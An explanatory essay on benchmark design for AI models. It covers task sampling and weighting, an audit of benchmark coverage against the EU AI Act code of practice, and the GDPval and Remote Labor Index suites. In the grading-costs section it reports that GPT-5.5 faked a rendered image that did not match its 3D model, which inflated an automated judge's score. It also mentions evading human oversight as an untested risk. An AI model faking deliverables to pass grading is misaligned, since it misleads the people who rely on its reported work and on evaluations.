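Suppose a consultancy wants a model for its office work. It defines the target as everything its staff delivered to clients last year, so its records of those jobs are the sampling frame, the list from which it draws a sample. It sorts the jobs into reports, spreadsheets and slides, and weights each kind by the hours staff spent on it. It then draws jobs at random within each kind, because staff might pick the tidy ones if they chose which jobs to submit. Finally, it gives the jobs to the models and grades the results. With random draws and correct weights, no model gains from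 having its best tasks over-represented, so the covariance behind task selection bias is zero.

The overall score is

score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃

where m is a model's average on one kind of task and p is the weight of that kind. If the consultancy publishes the three averages as well as the total, other users can put in their own weights. The figures here are invented:

| Kind of task | Model A | Model B | Consultancy's weights | Design studio's weights |
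|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80 | 65 | 60% | 10% |
| Spreadsheets | 60 | 62 | 30% | 30% |
| Slides | 40 | 62 | 10% | 60% |

B leads by 63 to 60 on a plain mean. With the consultancy's weights, A leads by 70 to 63.8, and with the studio's, B leads by 62.3 to 50. The studio can calculate its weighted scores without running either model.

Reweighting makes the average somewhat less precise. If the suite has ten tasks of each kind and scores vary equally within each kind, either user's weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 22 tasks, because ten of the 30 tasks carry most of the weight.

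Reweighting can't account for work that the suite leaves out. Suppose the consultancy's staff also spend a quarter of their time on calls with clients. The suite has no average for calls to multiply by 25%. Ignoring the calls is the same as assuming that A's lead on them equals its lead on everything else. A's lead of 6.2 points on the other three-quarters contributes 4.65 points to the total, so B would be the better choice overall if it led on calls by more than 18.6 points. That is quite possible, since B leads by 22 on slides.

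A label can hide such a gap, as "programming" did for Go. Searching for a user's kind of task is a sensible check before applying any weights, and it takes about five seconds with the tool that Diddee and colleagues built.

### How researchers choose tasks now

Few language-model benchmarks use items drawn this way. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 such benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used at least some items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, and 7.0% used only such items. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

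Convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get, is more common, but Bean and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it. They first report that 12.3% of benchmarks use only convenience sampling and "another" 27.0% use it for some of their items, which would total 39.3%. Later they give 27.0% as the share that use it at all. Their figures for reuse also conflict. They write that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, but in their detailed results 42.6% reuse data from earlier benchmarks alone, and 38.2% use exams and other existing sources. The share that reuse data from either earlier benchmarks or human exams must therefore be at least 42.6%. The 16% figure for statistical tests or uncertainty estimates is consistent.

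These shares also depend on the reviewers' judgment. Two people read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points between two practices therefore means little, but random sampling is clearly rare.

Material reused in a benchmark still reflects the purpose it was written for. AIME, an American mathematics competition that language-model developers often use as a test, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those problems wouldn't predict success with larger numbers, which language models find hard.

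They recommend that benchmark makers define what they are measuring, list what they leave out, and score each part of the target separately. Makers should then use random or stratified sampling (drawing separately from each kind of task), explain and test the effect of any reused data, hold some items back to detect contamination, and justify the number of items. A small, well-drawn set can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. Their checklist doesn't include stating how much each kind of task should count. This omission matters because a suite can sample every kind properly and still give a misleading total.

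### Comparing existing tests with a list

A list of kinds can also reveal gaps in existing tests. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act names capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful general models should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and TruthfulQA. They first checked a language model's labels against experts' labels for 597 of the questions. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. They then had the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label every question.

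| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

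On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested hallucination and 31.2% tested reliability. A question could have several labels, so the category shares add up to more than 100%.

The large numbers are not very reliable. MMLU supplies most of the hallucination questions, because a wrong answer to any factual question counted as a hallucination. Roughly 100,000 of the audit's 115,700 MMLU questions are practice questions that come with the benchmark but aren't part of its test. The labelling model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe.

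The zeros are more reliable, since a model that labels this generously would probably have found something. But they apply only to these six benchmarks, which all use questions with fixed answers. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests. Public tests of AI research ability, such as METR's RE-Bench and OpenAI's PaperBench, also existed by then. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites the audit as finding no coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", a much broader claim than the evidence supports. The audit does show that a developer who reports only scores on these six benchmarks has provided no evidence about several of the dangers on the EU's list.

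We can't decide how much testing is enough by counting questions. The code gives no weights, and one realistic experiment on whether an agent evades oversight could be worth more than a thousand quiz questions about it.

### Two suites built from paid work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 start from work that people are paid to do, but they draw on different lists. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation,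 based on their own work.

The team chose occupations by a rule but largely let the professionals choose the tasks within them. The professionals matched their tasks to O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. The 220 tasks that the team published and graded cover 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of its 1,470 specific tasks. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, whatever its wages or number of workers, so the unweighted average doesn't reflect shares of the economy.

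In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed 21 that didn't suit a standard test. They advertised in the other 43 and bought finished projects from freelancers, usually with the client's brief, the input files and the work delivered. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio editing and game development. On average, freelancers had spent about as long on these projects as on a random sample of Upwork jobs. This is good evidence that the projects are the right size, but not that they represent the work in the 41 missing categories.

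| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks graded | 220 | 240 |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value or price | $175 | $200 |
| Average time to grade one result | over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94% |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 in October 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

In GDPval, experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work or called it a tie, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Graders could sometimes recognize a model's work by its style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good a response to the brief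 as the freelancer's.

The 94% agreement on the Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence of shared standards than it looks. If each evaluator rejected a random 97% of projects, two of them would still agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), and in 2025 nearly every project was a clear failure. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves. GDPval's 71% agreement is probably better evidence, because two graders choosing at random would agree only about half the time.

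The models in the table are now more than a year old. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score had risen to 15.8% by the summer of 2026. According to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), Anthropic reported scores in November of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. GDPval's 47.6% is from October 2025, and current models would probably do much better.

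### Why the scores were so far apart

GPT-5's scores of 39.0% and 1.7% were both sound, but they measured different things. In October 2025, someone could have cited the first as evidence that AI was close to matching professionals, or the second as evidence that it could hardly do any paid work.

Stricter grading doesn't seem to explain the gap. GDPval counts a usable result as a loss if the professional's was better. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, 48% acceptable but weaker than the human work, and 23% better than it. If GDPval had graded only on whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80%, and the gap would have been wider.

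The length of the jobs isn't a sufficient explanation either. Models did worse on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, found that success on that benchmark doesn't fall as the time a freelancer needed goes up. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a freelancer, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks typically end in a single file, often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many of the freelance projects need drawings, 3D models or video, and several files that have to match one another. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the agents' deliveries were incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent, for instance showing a house whose appearance changed between views. The agents did best at sound effects, logos,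 report writing and code for interactive charts.

A project also fails if any essential part fails. Suppose a model gets each essential part right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete 49% of projects with two such parts and only 3% of projects with ten. A moderate improvement on each part can therefore sharply increase the share of projects completed. At 90% per part, the model would complete 35% of the ten-part projects.

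The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a screen and mouse. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize drafts. Better models may therefore account for only part of the rise from 2.5%.

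### Using the results, and what they omit

A buyer can learn more from GDPval's separate results than from its average. Claude Opus 4.1 led overall and on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, but GPT-5 led on plain text, so a firm that needed only text had reason to choose GPT-5. Results for a single occupation are much less certain because each has only five graded tasks, so the standard error could be as high as 22 points.

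Nor does a win rate directly give the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If H is the time the work takes a person, R the review time, M the model's time and w its win rate, the average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review the model's work (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster than a person. With a win rate (w) of 0.39, the total comes to 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. A model that wins less than about 28% of comparisons would slow the professional down, because reviewing its work takes longer than it saves. This calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which experts found in about 3% of GPT-5's losses. It also treats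 every loss as unusable, which is too harsh.

Both suites omit much of what makes a job difficult. GDPval leaves out physical work, private personal data, specialized company software and communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes work with clients or teams, such as tutoring and project management, and work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Neither suite tests working with people, so averaging their scores wouldn't fill that gap.

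In both, the model also starts with a complete brief. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. In the Epoch AI review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such suites to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions.

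### What better sampling costs

Expert grading is the largest expense. The GDPval team collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all, which is about 2,000 hours of professionals' time per model at an hour each. The Remote Labor Index needs only about 137 hours of grading per model (240 projects, three evaluators, 11.4 minutes each), but running the agents is also expensive. With a limit of $150 per project, running Claude Fable 5 could cost up to $36,000.

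Automated grading is much cheaper than human grading but can badly distort the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators' results for older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, so it could help a buyer make a shortlist but not estimate how much work a model can finish.

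Samples stay small because grading is costly. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, even if the projects are treated as a random sample. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one project.

Keeping a test secret also conflicts with letting users inspect it. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their projects private so that developers can't train on them, which leaves buyers only ten to compare with their own work. The GDPval team published all 220 of its graded tasks, so anyone can check whether they are relevant, but developers can also prepare for them. An organization can avoid this conflict by testing models on its own unpublished work, as Epoch AI did, though Hong and colleagues report that this takes more effort than most standard benchmarks.

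Finally, the target changes as people use AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were finished by October 2025, some of them several years earlier. In the extreme case, if clients stopped hiring freelancers for any job a model could do, the model would fail at all the jobs still on offer, while its score on the old projects stayed at 41%. The makers of a suite could replace part of it each year with newly drawn work and leave the rest unchanged. Scores on the unchanged part would show how much the models had improved, and scores on the new part would show how well they handle the work people now pay for.
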